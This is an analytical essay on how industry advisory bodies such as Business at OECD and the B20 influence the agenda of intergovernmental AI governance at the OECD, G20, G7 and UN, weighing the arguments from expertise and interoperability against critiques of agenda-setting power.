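# How industry advisory bodies set the agenda of intergovernmental AI governance

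## What business advisory bodies are and how their advice reaches governments

A business advisory body is an organisation with a recognised role in presenting the collective view of business to an intergovernmental forum. An intergovernmental forum is a body in which governments agree texts, standards or plans together, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7, the G20 or the United Nations. Most large forums have a business advisory body, and some of these bodies date from the 1960s or earlier. They began covering artificial intelligence only recently.

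A ministerial meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 illustrates how these bodies deliver their advice. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a grouping of 46 countries and the European Union that works through the OECD, held the meeting alongside the India AI Impact Summit. Ministers from Singapore and Korea chaired the session (GPAI, 2026), which the programme listed as closed to the public (OECD, 2026). Ulrik Knudsen took part for Business at OECD, the official representative of business at the OECD, which is also known as BIAC after its older name, the Business and Industry Advisory Committee. Knudsen works for the IT company Netcompany and co-chairs the body's digital policy committee. Business at OECD says it asked the ministers for "proportionate and enabling" regulation, conditions that favour AI adoption, and investment in infrastructure, computing capacity, data access and skills.

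Knudsen had a seat but no vote. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, senior representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community sit with ministers in the GPAI Council. In the Plenary, the partnership's main working body, they may join the discussion but have no part in decisions. Because the meetings are closed, outsiders have little way to tell whether Knudsen's remarks changed anything the ministers agreed, and the same problem affects nearly every advisory channel of this kind.

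### How advisory status differs from lobbying, expert seats and standards work

Companies usually take part in business advisory bodies through national business federations. Business at OECD has more than 45 member federations, which by its own count represent over ten million companies. The federations nominate their own staff or people from member companies to some 30 policy groups, which agree positions by consensus. The positions have to be acceptable to companies as different as carmakers and cloud providers, so they probably lean towards broad requests and away from matters on which companies disagree. Multinational corporations also support the organisation directly with money and seconded staff.

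Each year, a business association in the G20's host country runs the B20, the G20's official business group, and finds sponsors for it. In South Africa in 2025, the sponsors included the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, the telecoms company MTN and the insurer SanlamAllianz, according to Krutham's *B20 Policy Impact Special Report* (2025). The financial group Sanlam commissioned the report from Krutham, a research consultancy, while Sanlam's chief executive was chairing a B20 task force. The report is a good source on how the process runs, but its judgments of how well the process works need more caution.

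A company can lobby privately without any formal recognition. It chooses which officials to approach, argues for its own interest, and often leaves no public record. An advisory body has standing with the forum itself, claims to speak for business as a whole, and publishes most of its formal papers. Large AI companies can use both routes or only the private one, since their executives do not need the B20 to reach G20 ministers. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that the guest list for the ministers' September 2026 meeting in North Carolina included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia in person, and Elon Musk by video.

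Business advice also reaches governments through expert groups, whose members advise as individuals with knowledge of the subject, even where an employer pays their salary. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024) reports that Francesca Rossi of IBM and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, chaired a meeting of the OECD's expert group on AI futures in November 2024. Expertise and representation are hard to separate here, because Business at OECD nominates some members of the OECD's AI expert network. Governments, trade unions, civil society and the internet technical community also nominate members, and the OECD secretariat adds others to balance the mix.

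Technical standards committees write and vote on specifications themselves, whereas advisory bodies only comment on texts that governments control. In the joint committee on AI of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, national standards bodies send the delegations that do this work, and company engineers fill many of the places.

### The forums that take up AI

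The OECD, which has 38 member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019, a Recommendation that sets out the OECD AI Principles. Its Digital Policy Committee works on AI through a Working Party on AI Governance. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began separately in 2020 with fifteen founding members and formed a partnership with the OECD in July 2024.

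The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. It produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the G7 has since added a voluntary reporting framework, which the OECD presents as a way to compare how developers reduce risks. The G20 has no secretariat of its own and depends on whichever government holds the presidency. Its leaders welcomed a set of AI principles in 2019. According to the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), the American presidency of 2026 has cut the agenda to four working groups, one of them on innovation. APEC, a grouping of 21 Pacific Rim economies, agreed its own AI initiative in 2025.

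In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments and others exchange views. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024. A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits have no charter, so the host decides whom to invite. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).

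### The five main channels

Business at OECD has the firmest legal basis of the five. The OECD Council established it in a 1962 decision as the interlocutor between the organisation and business, and the OECD now counts over 3,000 private sector representatives in its policy groups. They take part in the great majority of OECD committees, and its leaders meet the OECD's ambassadors and Secretary-General once a year. Its chair, writing for the Japanese federation Keidanren, called the annual meeting of OECD ministers the "grand final" of this process. On AI, it contributes to the Digital Policy Committee, the working party under it, and GPAI. It also comments on G7 work that runs through the OECD. Business at OECD's *Innovation and Technology* lists an April 2025 statement on the Hiroshima reporting framework.

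The B20 dates from 2010, and its role rests on custom. It is one of the G20's engagement groups, which are recognised outside groups that advise the forum. Others represent labour (L20), civil society (C20) and think tanks (T20). G20 leaders first welcomed the B20's work in their 2011 Cannes declaration. In a survey for a review of the G20's first cycle of presidencies, 95% of members placed the B20 among the most valuable engagement groups, compared with 80% for the T20 and 50% for the L20, though only 25% thought the arrangements for consulting engagement groups were effective (G20, 2025). The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about twenty responses.

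The host government can change how business advises the G20. For 2026 the White House chose the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, to lead business engagement, and officials called the B20 structure "cumbersome", according to Fox Business' *Business Roundtable to lead corporate engagement at G20*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which organises the B20 in the United States, still held its summit and promised an agenda consistent with the administration's vision. The hosts cut most engagement groups from the process, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Trump’s 2026 G20 Agenda*, and American think tanks announced an informal version of the T20 in Brookings' *Informal T20*. The B20 was demoted, but business gained a second channel, which includes a meeting of chief executives planned for 12 December at a golf resort owned by President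 Trump, two days before the leaders' summit.

The B7 plays the same role for the G7. It has no founding document and grew out of joint meetings and statements by the member countries' national business federations, which were already addressing G8 leaders in the 2000s. The host country's federation chairs it and passes its recommendations to the presidency. On AI, its recommendations would most naturally address the Hiroshima process and whatever each new presidency adds to it.

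APEC's leaders created the APEC Business Advisory Council in 1995. Each economy appoints up to three business people, who report to the leaders every year and meet them in person. Because governments choose its members, the council is harder to describe as an outside pressure on governments. Its AI advice goes to APEC's ministers and leaders.

The International Chamber of Commerce, founded in 1919, has held consultative status at the United Nations since 1946 and observer status in the General Assembly since 2016. Consultative status rests on Article 71 of the UN Charter, which allows consultation with non-governmental organisations. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Arrangements for consultation with non-governmental organizations* describes such consultation as an important means of furthering the Charter's purposes. Charities and professional associations can obtain the status on the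 same terms, so business has no reserved place. The chamber has long coordinated business input to UN talks on the internet and digital policy, and the Global Dialogue is the obvious next place for it to present its views on AI.

The channels overlap considerably. Business at OECD is a network partner to each B20 presidency, and the British branch of the International Chamber of Commerce supplied a co-chair for the B20's digital task force in 2025. A view that becomes established in one body can spread to several others without anyone planning it.

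### One year of the B20

South Africa's 2025 cycle shows the usual sequence. The government set the themes of its presidency, including debt, disaster recovery and critical minerals, and placed AI and data governance under one of three G20 task forces. Business Unity South Africa, a national business association, ran the B20. In each cycle, the chair invites companies and business associations across the G20 to apply for membership. Firms with spare public policy staff are the most likely to apply, and if no applicant raises a particular concern at this stage, someone has to find a sponsor for it later.

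In February the organisers launched eight B20 task forces in Cape Town, each with around 250 participants who met online. They limited South African members to a third of the places to make room for other countries. The choice of task forces is the first filter on subjects, because a subject without one has no obvious group to write about it. AI had no task force of its own and went to the one on digital transformation. B20 South Africa's *Digital Transformation Task Force* lists "human-centric" AI governance as one of four priorities, alongside internet access, digital skills and public digital infrastructure.

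Chairs and co-chairs steer the discussion and carry the results to officials. An executive of the technology investor Naspers chaired the digital group, which wrote the B20's AI advice. The group's co-chairs came from Microsoft, Mastercard, the mobile operator Vodacom and several smaller organisations, but none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Telecoms and payments firms were therefore well represented in the leadership, while the companies at the technical frontier were mostly absent. During drafting, co-chairs can add subjects they care about or ask for softer wording on those they find awkward.

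Each task force also has a "knowledge partner", usually a consulting firm, that supplies research and helps write the paper. Deloitte and Boston Consulting Group have both filled this role in past cycles. With 250 members commenting, whoever writes the first draft has real influence, because later readers mostly react to what is already there. Business figures whom Krutham interviewed listed effective knowledge partners among the conditions for a successful B20.

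The South African task forces had first drafts by June, reviewed new versions in August and finished in early September. The B20 then gave the G20 presidency 30 recommendations, according to an update from the B20 sherpa reproduced in *B20 South Africa 2025* (2025) by CAIA, a chemical industry association. That is an average of fewer than four for each of the eight groups, which means many items must drop out or shrink to a clause within a broader recommendation.

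After the handover, the B20 has no seat of its own in the negotiations. The G20's sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives, steer the talks on everything outside finance, while finance ministers and central bankers run a parallel track. The two tracks hold more than a hundred meetings a year, and by September officials in the working groups have been drafting for months. So the B20 chair and task force chairs court working groups, ministers and sherpas all year, and some G20 members have asked for closer contact with engagement groups while presidencies are still choosing priorities. Outside organisations can occasionally join the negotiations. The Institute for Economic Justice (2026), a progressive South African research group, took part in negotiating the 2025 leaders' declaration as an official partner of the host's sherpa team.

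The declaration needs consensus, so a single government can strike out a sentence that everyone else accepts. Governments can also add points that no engagement group raised. When a B20 phrase appears in the final text, it may have come from the B20, from the presidency's own priorities, or from an OECD paper that both had read.

The order was different in 2026, when G20 ministers issued their AI text before the B20 summit. The Chamber named the chairs of four task forces on 16 July, including David Zapolsky of Amazon for innovation, which covers AI (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Business Leaders from Citadel, Dow, GE Vernova and Amazon*, 2026). The ministers' text came out less than seven weeks later, on 2 September, and the Chamber's policy chief praised their focus the same day (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity*, 2026). The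 B20 summit followed on 9 to 11 November, after which the role passed to the United Kingdom for 2027 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *B20 USA Summit Concludes With Call to Action for Global Growth*, 2026). On the eve of the summit, Diplomatic Courier's *In Washington, B20 Attendees Consider How to Turn Policy into Investment* (2026) described a growth agenda for governments built on energy, trade and AI. Task force members may well have advised officials over the summer. But because the ministers' AI text was already public, the formal recommendations could influence only the leaders' summit of 14 and 15 December.

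### The same journey through an OECD committee

Business gets involved earlier at the OECD. After a forum and a conference on AI in 2016 and 2017, the organisation's digital committee agreed in May 2018 to convene experts to scope a set of principles. More than 50 people from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and academia met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The committee turned their output into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text in March. The OECD Council adopted it on 22 May.

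An item could enter the text when the secretariat and the committee chose the experts, or during the expert group's four meetings. It could drop out when delegates wrote the draft, when another committee objected, or when the Council met. Business people took part before a draft existed. In June, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the same text, so anything industry experts had secured in the OECD group quickly reached the G20 without passing through the B20.

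GPAI has since formalised this early access. Its Steering Group prepares agendas and the work programme between Plenary meetings, and the concept note that GPAI (2024) approved lets business, civil society and the other stakeholder groups propose agenda items there. The Steering Group cannot make decisions; the Plenary makes them by consensus among governments. The right to propose items is still valuable for agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems governments discuss, and in what terms, before anyone drafts a rule. Business shares this right with unions and civil society, which weakens any simple claim that business has privileged access, but how far each group can use the right depends on its staff and money.

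The OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021) rated the committee's work from 2009 to 2020 highly and singled out the making of the AI Recommendation as good practice. Business, unions and civil society all told the evaluators they were satisfied with their part in it. The evaluation also found that fewer delegates were travelling from national capitals to the meetings, and it urged the committee to keep a balance of interests among the outside organisations it hears. It did not connect these findings, but a committee with fewer specialist officials in the room might rely more on outside representatives who always attend.

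### Growth and interoperability, and catastrophic safety

Two sets of priorities compete for space in these forums. One is the growth and interoperability agenda, which aims to speed up investment in AI and its spread through the economy, and to make national rules compatible enough that a firm can operate across borders without starting compliance afresh. The AI Prosperity Objectives that G20 (2026) ministers issued in September illustrate the growth half of this agenda, as they discuss productivity, competitiveness, reviving factories and support for small firms.

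The catastrophic safety agenda focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm from AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control over advanced systems. Its measures typically apply to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. These measures include tests for dangerous capabilities before release, protection of models against theft, and agreed conditions under which a developer must stop. Some supporters also want international institutions to check compliance.

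One measure can serve both agendas. A common format for reporting AI incidents, which the OECD has published, spares companies from filling in a different form in every country and helps governments notice the same dangerous failure in several places. The OECD's 2024 revision of its Recommendation strengthened the call for interoperable rules and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm. G20 ministers (2026) tied long-term growth to "secure and reliable" deployment, although those words could cover anything from fewer software crashes to protection against catastrophe.

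The agendas conflict when safety requires delay, disclosure or a new institution. Stan reported that before the September meeting a White House official set out the American position that G20 members should create no new bodies to govern AI. A proposal for an international inspectorate would have little chance against that position. Even when the agendas don't conflict, they can compete for space in the leaders' declaration. Several G20 governments want shorter declarations, and some have suggested a limit of five pages or 5,000 words for all topics, from trade to health.

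## The case for business advice and the case that it narrows the agenda

If growth and catastrophic risk compete for a few pages in a leaders' declaration, it matters who advises governments on what to include. Defenders of business advisory bodies think governments would write worse AI rules without them. Critics think these bodies help decide which problems governments notice, and that subjects awkward for business tend to be left out. Both could be right, because accurate advice can still omit a subject.

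### What companies know

Business at OECD defended corporate influence in a paper for the OECD Competition Committee's June 2025 session on the subject. *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking* (2025) is about competition law and mentions AI only in passing, but most of its arguments would apply in any committee. Business at OECD argues that companies see from the inside how a market works, so officials who never hear from them are more likely to step in against harmless conduct. It also objects to suspicion of corporate influence, arguing that everyone who petitions a government wants something, and it credits progressive campaigners with changing American antitrust policy under President Biden. It therefore wants officials to weigh what a submission contains and disregard who sent it. It adds that companies share the right to petition government, which American, German and European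 law all protect.

The knowledge argument looks stronger for AI than for most industries. Developers hold the records of how they trained a model, what their internal tests found and how customers misuse the product, and outsiders can reconstruct little of that. For example, a government that wants to require incident reports needs to know what companies already log and what it would cost them to log more. Hanni Rosenbaum, executive director of Business at OECD, writes in *Fostering Effective Participation of Business in the Policy Cycle*, an essay for an OECD collection, that laws get better the more, and the earlier, governments consult citizens and businesses. She also asks governments to consider alternatives to regulation first and to give due attention to voluntary business initiatives, so her case for early consultation comes with a preference about its outcome.

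### What divergent rules cost

Business at OECD's second argument is specific to AI. *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the month of the New Delhi summit, warns that fragmented rules raise trade costs for companies and confuse the people who use AI. Separate paperwork for each country costs a start-up roughly as much as it costs Microsoft, so divergence hurts small firms most. Some will stay out of smaller markets, leaving customers there with less choice. The paper's remedies include mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's product checks, and the use of international standards developed by industry.

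This is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't show how strict they should be. A worldwide duty to test models for dangerous capabilities before release would end fragmentation just as well as a worldwide decision to leave developers alone. Business at OECD accepts part of this point, at least for data, where it wants freer transfers across borders without a race to the bottom in standards. But the same paper lists mandatory disclosure of source code or model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) among the barriers that governments should reduce. Companies have real reasons to guard these, including the risk of theft, though inspectors might also have real reasons to see them.

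### The claim to openness

A recognised body publishes most of its advice, so critics can read it and argue back, which private lobbying seldom allows. In the 2025 note, Business at OECD asks policymakers to hold hearings and workshops, balance attendance at their events and refuse privileged access to any one group. Yet its brochure for potential supporters advertises "privileged and unique access" to OECD committees at an early stage of policymaking. Trade unions also have recognised status, but a campaign group without it could fairly object to this access.

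The B20's organisers make a related case based on their process. *Business Leaders Shaping the Global Policy Landscape* (2024), an article in the Brazilian journal CEBRI-Revista, reports that the B20 in Brazil gathered more than 1,200 business representatives from 42 countries. Members voted on priority themes at the opening meetings, debated drafts in further rounds from February to July, and sent in 1,695 contributions. The organisers told every task force to avoid agendas centred on one sector or organisation and to base its proposals on facts. If the process works as they describe, it filters out special pleading, because a company that wants a favour has to persuade many other firms, including some of its customers or competitors, that the favour is sound policy.

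This argument is weakest for small firms. Rosenbaum concedes that they struggle to organise as large companies can, and that many businesses lack the information and resources to take part in policymaking. She thinks representative associations can fill the gap, but that depends on whether an association's small members have as much say in its positions as the companies that second staff to it.

### Who supplies the evidence

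Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington tested part of the expertise argument on American data in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They studied 40 federal consultations on AI, run by ten agencies, that had led to some government response. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 public comments, mainly by dropping those shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns. They then used language models to extract every source cited in each comment, checked the extraction against hand-labelled comments, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

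Companies cited less than any other kind of organisation. For the same length of text, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at around eight times the rate of companies, which mostly cited websites. These results count against both the view that business brings the evidence and the theory of capture in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that public comments on their own give industry an information advantage.

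Because citations measure documentation, the study does not settle whether companies know more. A cloud provider that explains how it detects abuse of its service may give an agency valuable information without citing anyone. Tran and colleagues nevertheless interpret the pattern as a difference in role, classing businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow the options in front of a regulator, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen them. That seems too generous to civil society. A group can cite research, statutes and news reports in equal measure, all to push one conclusion, and Tran and colleagues did not record which options each comment supported.

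Trade associations are the closest match in the data to a business advisory body. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies and government documents at more than twice the rate, but did not differ reliably from companies in how often they cited research articles. If Business at OECD and the B20 resemble trade associations, their advice would probably be well informed about existing regulation but include little of the science of AI risk.

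Self-citation did not follow the same divide between sectors. Of 779 commenters, 38 produced 55% of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses. It is unclear whether any of this influenced regulators, since many of the consultations have not produced a rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

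### Power over what never comes up

Most critics of business influence accept that companies have useful knowledge. They object that some subjects are never raised, an argument that draws on an old dispute in political science. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied New Haven by taking contested decisions and recording whose proposals won. Different people won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses disputes that never reach a decision. They argued that a group also has power if it can confine public debate to issues that do it no harm. Their example is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but stays silent there because he expects to look disloyal or find himself alone. A researcher who counts votes would see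 no power at work, because no vote took place.

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compares two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. For most of that time, the company did not openly fight the issue. Crenson argued that it didn't need to, because people in Gary expected its opposition and its reputation discouraged them from raising the subject.

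Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power works best when it shapes what people want, so that no grievance forms. An official who sincerely believes that AI policy is about getting companies to adopt AI has no objection for anyone to suppress. The claim is plausible but very hard to test, because a researcher has to work out what the official would have wanted under other conditions. Lukes suggested watching what people do when the pressure on them lifts.

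Defenders of Dahl's approach reasonably objected that countless things never happen, so a researcher needs a reason to blame power for one absence and not the others. On AI there is such a reason, because governments discussed catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park in 2023. If a later text omits the subject, it makes sense to ask why.

### Lobbying, investment and framing

Scholars often divide business power in world politics into three kinds, as Doris Fuchs did in *Business Power in Global Governance* (2007). Instrumental power is direct influence through lobbying, donations, and attendance at meetings. Examples include Business at OECD's submissions and the B20's meetings with sherpas. Evidence of it is relatively easy to collect because meetings and papers leave records, but a record of a meeting does not show that anyone changed their mind.

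Companies' structural power comes from their ability to invest elsewhere. Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Elected governments need jobs and growth, and companies decide whether to supply them, so officials look after business without being asked. A government that hopes for a data centre may drop an idea for a licensing rule before any company has heard of it, and no lobbying register would record this. Advisory bodies such as the B20 lack this power because they have no investments of their own to move, but their member companies have it, and governments know that.

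Discursive power lies in framing, which means deciding what kind of problem something is. Business at OECD's 2026 paper, for example, cites a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries in which 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, and presents low trust within organisations as one of the main obstacles to realising AI's potential. If low trust is the problem, safety measures are justified because they make people more comfortable with the technology. Someone worried about dangerous systems would first ask whether the systems are safe, since more trust in an unsafe system makes matters worse. Both readings fit the survey, but a government that adopts the first will probably ask for different measures than one that adopts the second.

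Organisers of the B20 know that defining problems is political. *Business Leaders Shaping the Global Policy Landscape* acknowledges that what counts as a problem is open to debate. The article also sets out working rules that could exclude a subject even if nobody opposed it. Recommendations had to be simple, easy for every G20 country to carry out, measurable, and likely to have an effect in the near term. These rules are sensible for a group with seven months and a busy audience, and they suit subjects such as digital skills and paperless customs. They are a poor fit for loss of control over advanced AI, because nobody can date the danger, few countries host the companies concerned, and the remedies may need institutions that do not exist. Bachrach and Baratz had this sort of routine practice in mind as well as deliberate obstruction. Some proposals on advanced AI would still satisfy every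 rule, such as a request that governments count how many developers publish their safety test results.

### What 17 interviews found

For evidence on AI in particular, critics often cite *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were American, with a few from Britain and the European Union, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose models at the time. The interviewers asked what AI regulation should achieve, showed each person a table of ways industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most.

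Interviewees described agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy, 10 for influence over academics and 9 for information management. They described companies that warned of an arms race with China, presented safety and innovation as mutually exclusive, or ran workshops for policymakers on which harms deserve attention. Several thought that companies' voluntary safety policies had in effect set the agenda for later regulation. One congressional source said that companies like to fight over technical details, where officials can only argue on the companies' terms.

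An interviewee at a technical research organisation called industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments so often defer to it. Business at OECD and the B20 exist to produce such agreed positions. Two European interviewees added that large companies may have more control over what an association decides.

Wei and colleagues also report that most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, meaning turned it against the public interest. The two results are compatible because people can see heavy influence over a debate that has not yet produced much law, and in early 2024 the United States was enforcing no rules on general-purpose AI. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and without an agreed goal it is hard to tell when policy is working against it. When they worried about the outcome, they mostly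 feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the theory, popular at the time, that big developers wanted strict rules to keep smaller rivals out.

The figure of 15 should be read with caution because the researchers chose interviewees for their expertise and through personal referrals, left out the companies, and showed everyone a list that included agenda-setting. They also studied only harmful influence. The interviews are good evidence that informed outsiders regarded agenda-setting as a main channel of influence in early 2024, but they cannot show how often it worked.

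### What 100 news articles found

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used earlier research and press reports to list 27 patterns of corporate capture in five categories, from lobbying and the hiring of former officials to hype, "ethics washing" and disregard for existing law. They found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles. The most common argument accompanying them was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%.

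The 100 articles come from two sources. Seventy-five are Reuters stories from the months around four events between 2023 and 2025: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The researchers searched for news on AI policy, filtered the Reuters headlines for relevant words, picked out those that concerned regulation and drew a sample. They drew the other 25 at random from articles the team had been sharing, a pool they chose because it dealt with capture. Lobbying appears in 40% of those 25 articles and in 3% of the Reuters stories. Most of that gap must come from how the researchers picked the articles, so the figure for the whole set is a poor measure of how common lobbying is.

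Even the Reuters sample cannot measure frequency, because journalists write about quarrels, threats and famous executives and rarely cover routine meetings of an OECD working party. Two people coded each article separately, and their lists matched exactly for 21 of the 100 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is a normal method for material like this, but the disagreement suggests that another team might have arrived at a different total. Birhane and colleagues write that their study does not try to quantify the extent of capture and cannot link the patterns to regulatory outcomes.

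The list's breadth is another difficulty. Some of the most frequent patterns involve companies that break or stretch copyright, privacy or competition law, which is serious but is not evidence of who decides what governments discuss. The list of suspect arguments also includes the complaint that rules are inconsistent from place to place, which appears in 7% of the articles and is the interoperability argument in Business at OECD's 2026 paper. This complaint counts as a narrative that helps to justify capture, and the method has no step for checking whether it is true in a given case, so a company that faces twenty incompatible rules would get the same label as one that invents the problem.

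Neither study examines the formal advisory bodies. Wei and colleagues cover only American policy and mention industry's weight on advisory councils in a footnote. The list that Birhane and colleagues use counts direct involvement in rulemaking only when it has no legal mandate or authorisation, and Business at OECD has such a mandate. Its papers could still count as lobbying under the list, but nobody has coded them. Critics who apply these findings to the B20 or Business at OECD are reasoning by analogy. The analogy may hold, given what the interviewees said about industry consensus, but it could also fail because a body that needs the agreement of dozens of federations cannot easily run a campaign for one developer.

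### Real expertise, selectively supplied

The two cases overlap most on expertise. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired several senior officials who used to fight cybercrime. These former officials gave Congress useful information from experience, mixed with points that suited the company. Other interviewees saw the same habit in AI developers, who publicised responsible uses of their systems and disclosed less than before about how they built them. Such advice can leave an official with a lopsided picture even if every statement in it is correct.

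Business at OECD responds that officials can make up their own minds. Its 2025 note borrows a definition of undue influence from English case law on gifts, where the test is whether pressure has overridden a person's free will. By this definition, influence is undue when it can "coerce or compel", while persuasion is acceptable. The agenda power that concerns critics, in Bachrach and Baratz's sense and still more in Lukes's, works without compulsion, so hardly any of it could count as undue.

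The note is more convincing about competition authorities. They are mostly independent, employ specialists, and can demand documents from companies under threat of penalties, so they can more easily catch selective evidence. Intergovernmental AI forums are much less able to do this, because neither the G20 nor the OECD can order an AI company to hand over test results. An OECD secretariat paper for the same session, as summarised by the Australian policy library APO, found the potential for undue influence especially worrying where market power contributes to political power or where the policy area is uncertain, as in digital markets. Both conditions apply to advanced AI.

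### The facts in dispute

The disagreement would be much smaller if people knew more about a few factual questions, including whether forums can check what business tells them. Selective advice does a lot of damage if the OECD secretariat and national delegations rely on industry for their basic picture of what AI systems can do, but limited damage if they draw on safety institutes, academics and unions that know the subject well.

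It would also help to know whether business papers leave out risks that their own members take seriously. Several frontier AI companies publish policies on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. If those subjects get less attention in the joint papers of the advisory bodies these companies belong to, then the process of reaching consensus has narrowed the agenda, whether or not anyone intended it. If the bodies do raise catastrophic risk and governments leave it out, critics are wrong to blame the bodies for the omission.

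The critics must also show that what business bodies omit affects official texts, since a subject these bodies never mention may still enter a text through a presidency, a scientific panel or a summit. The evidence of business influence is stronger if a risk disappeared from a draft after business commented on it than if the host government had already dropped it. Most drafts and comments at this level stay private, so researchers usually have to compare the published business papers with the published official texts.

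The last dispute is about interoperability. Defenders assume that common rules mostly remove waste, while critics suspect that the rules end up only as strict as the most reluctant government or company will accept. Deciding between them requires checking which duties the common framework contains and whether any country gave up a stricter rule to join it, because the word "interoperability" in a communiqué doesn't show either.

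## The view that governments or AI companies set the agenda

The argument so far has assumed that business advisory bodies have meaningful influence. Many scholars of international relations would doubt this, expecting governments to choose the topics and business bodies to adjust their advice to match. Some critics of the AI industry question whether industry wants to keep catastrophic safety off the agenda. In their view, the companies that build the most powerful models helped put extreme risks on the agenda and have gained from doing so.

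### Why large markets matter

*All Politics Is Global* (2007), by the American political scientist Daniel Drezner, is a well-known version of the state-centred argument. It argues that a government's influence on international rules comes mainly from the size of its home market. Foreign companies that want to sell there adapt to its rules unasked, and the government can threaten to shut out those that don't. Governments prefer international rules that resemble their own, because changing domestic rules costs firms and voters money. When the largest markets, which for Drezner meant the United States and the European Union, want similar things, an effective common standard tends to follow. When they disagree, they build rival standards or sign a text that nobody enforces, which he called a sham standard. Drezner argues that companies and campaign groups can affect the details but seldom decide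 the outcome.

Beth Simmons made a related argument about finance in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001). The dominant financial centre, in practice the United States, changes its rules for its own reasons, and other countries decide whether to copy them. Some do because investors reward them for it. If countries don't gain from copying and their lax rules harm the United States, it presses them to change, as it did over money laundering.

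This reasoning is discouraging for anyone who wants international AI safety rules. Most frontier AI companies are American, so lax American rules endanger other countries more than lax rules in most other countries endanger Americans. The US government therefore has little reason to use its leverage, even though it has more than any other government. China is the main exception, since its developers could cause harm in the United States, but it is also the least likely to yield to American pressure.

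The 2026 G20 largely fits a state-centred view. The White House chose its own business adviser, and the organisers of the demoted B20 promised to follow the administration's vision. An adviser whom the host can replace has good reason to agree with the host. Research on bank regulation also supports some scepticism about industry influence. Kevin Young found that large banks' access to the Basel regulators did not reliably bring influence.

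But Drezner and Simmons were explaining which rules governments adopt, and market size matters less to a forum's agenda. South Africa has a small market and still chose the themes of its G20 year. A host like this can get a subject discussed, though governments with large markets can still keep the discussion from producing a rule. The theory also leaves open where a government's preferences come from. If they depend on what change would cost domestic firms, as Drezner thought, companies may have persuaded their governments long before the international talks begin.

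### When Washington changes course

If powerful governments set the agenda, a change of position in Washington should appear in international texts fairly soon, even if papers from business groups stay the same. The host government's choice of subject should be just as visible. When Britain held the first AI summit in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak stressed the possibility of existential risk while keeping regulation light and friendly to business, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*. Britain could choose the subject without committing itself to strict rules.

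American policy in 2026 provides a harder test. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), officials in the Trump administration had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months, but their statements and actions changed after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. By September, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advocacy groups were asking the White House to be more open about its voluntary AI safety framework.

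The G20 ministers' text of the same month focuses on growth and barely reflects this, and American officials still opposed any new international body for AI. A defender of the state-centred view could answer that the White House prefers to handle dangerous models at home with its own companies, where it gives up no control. That is plausible and fits Drezner's point that governments avoid changing their own arrangements. But a theory that fits both a shift in the G20 text and the lack of one predicts less than it first seemed to.

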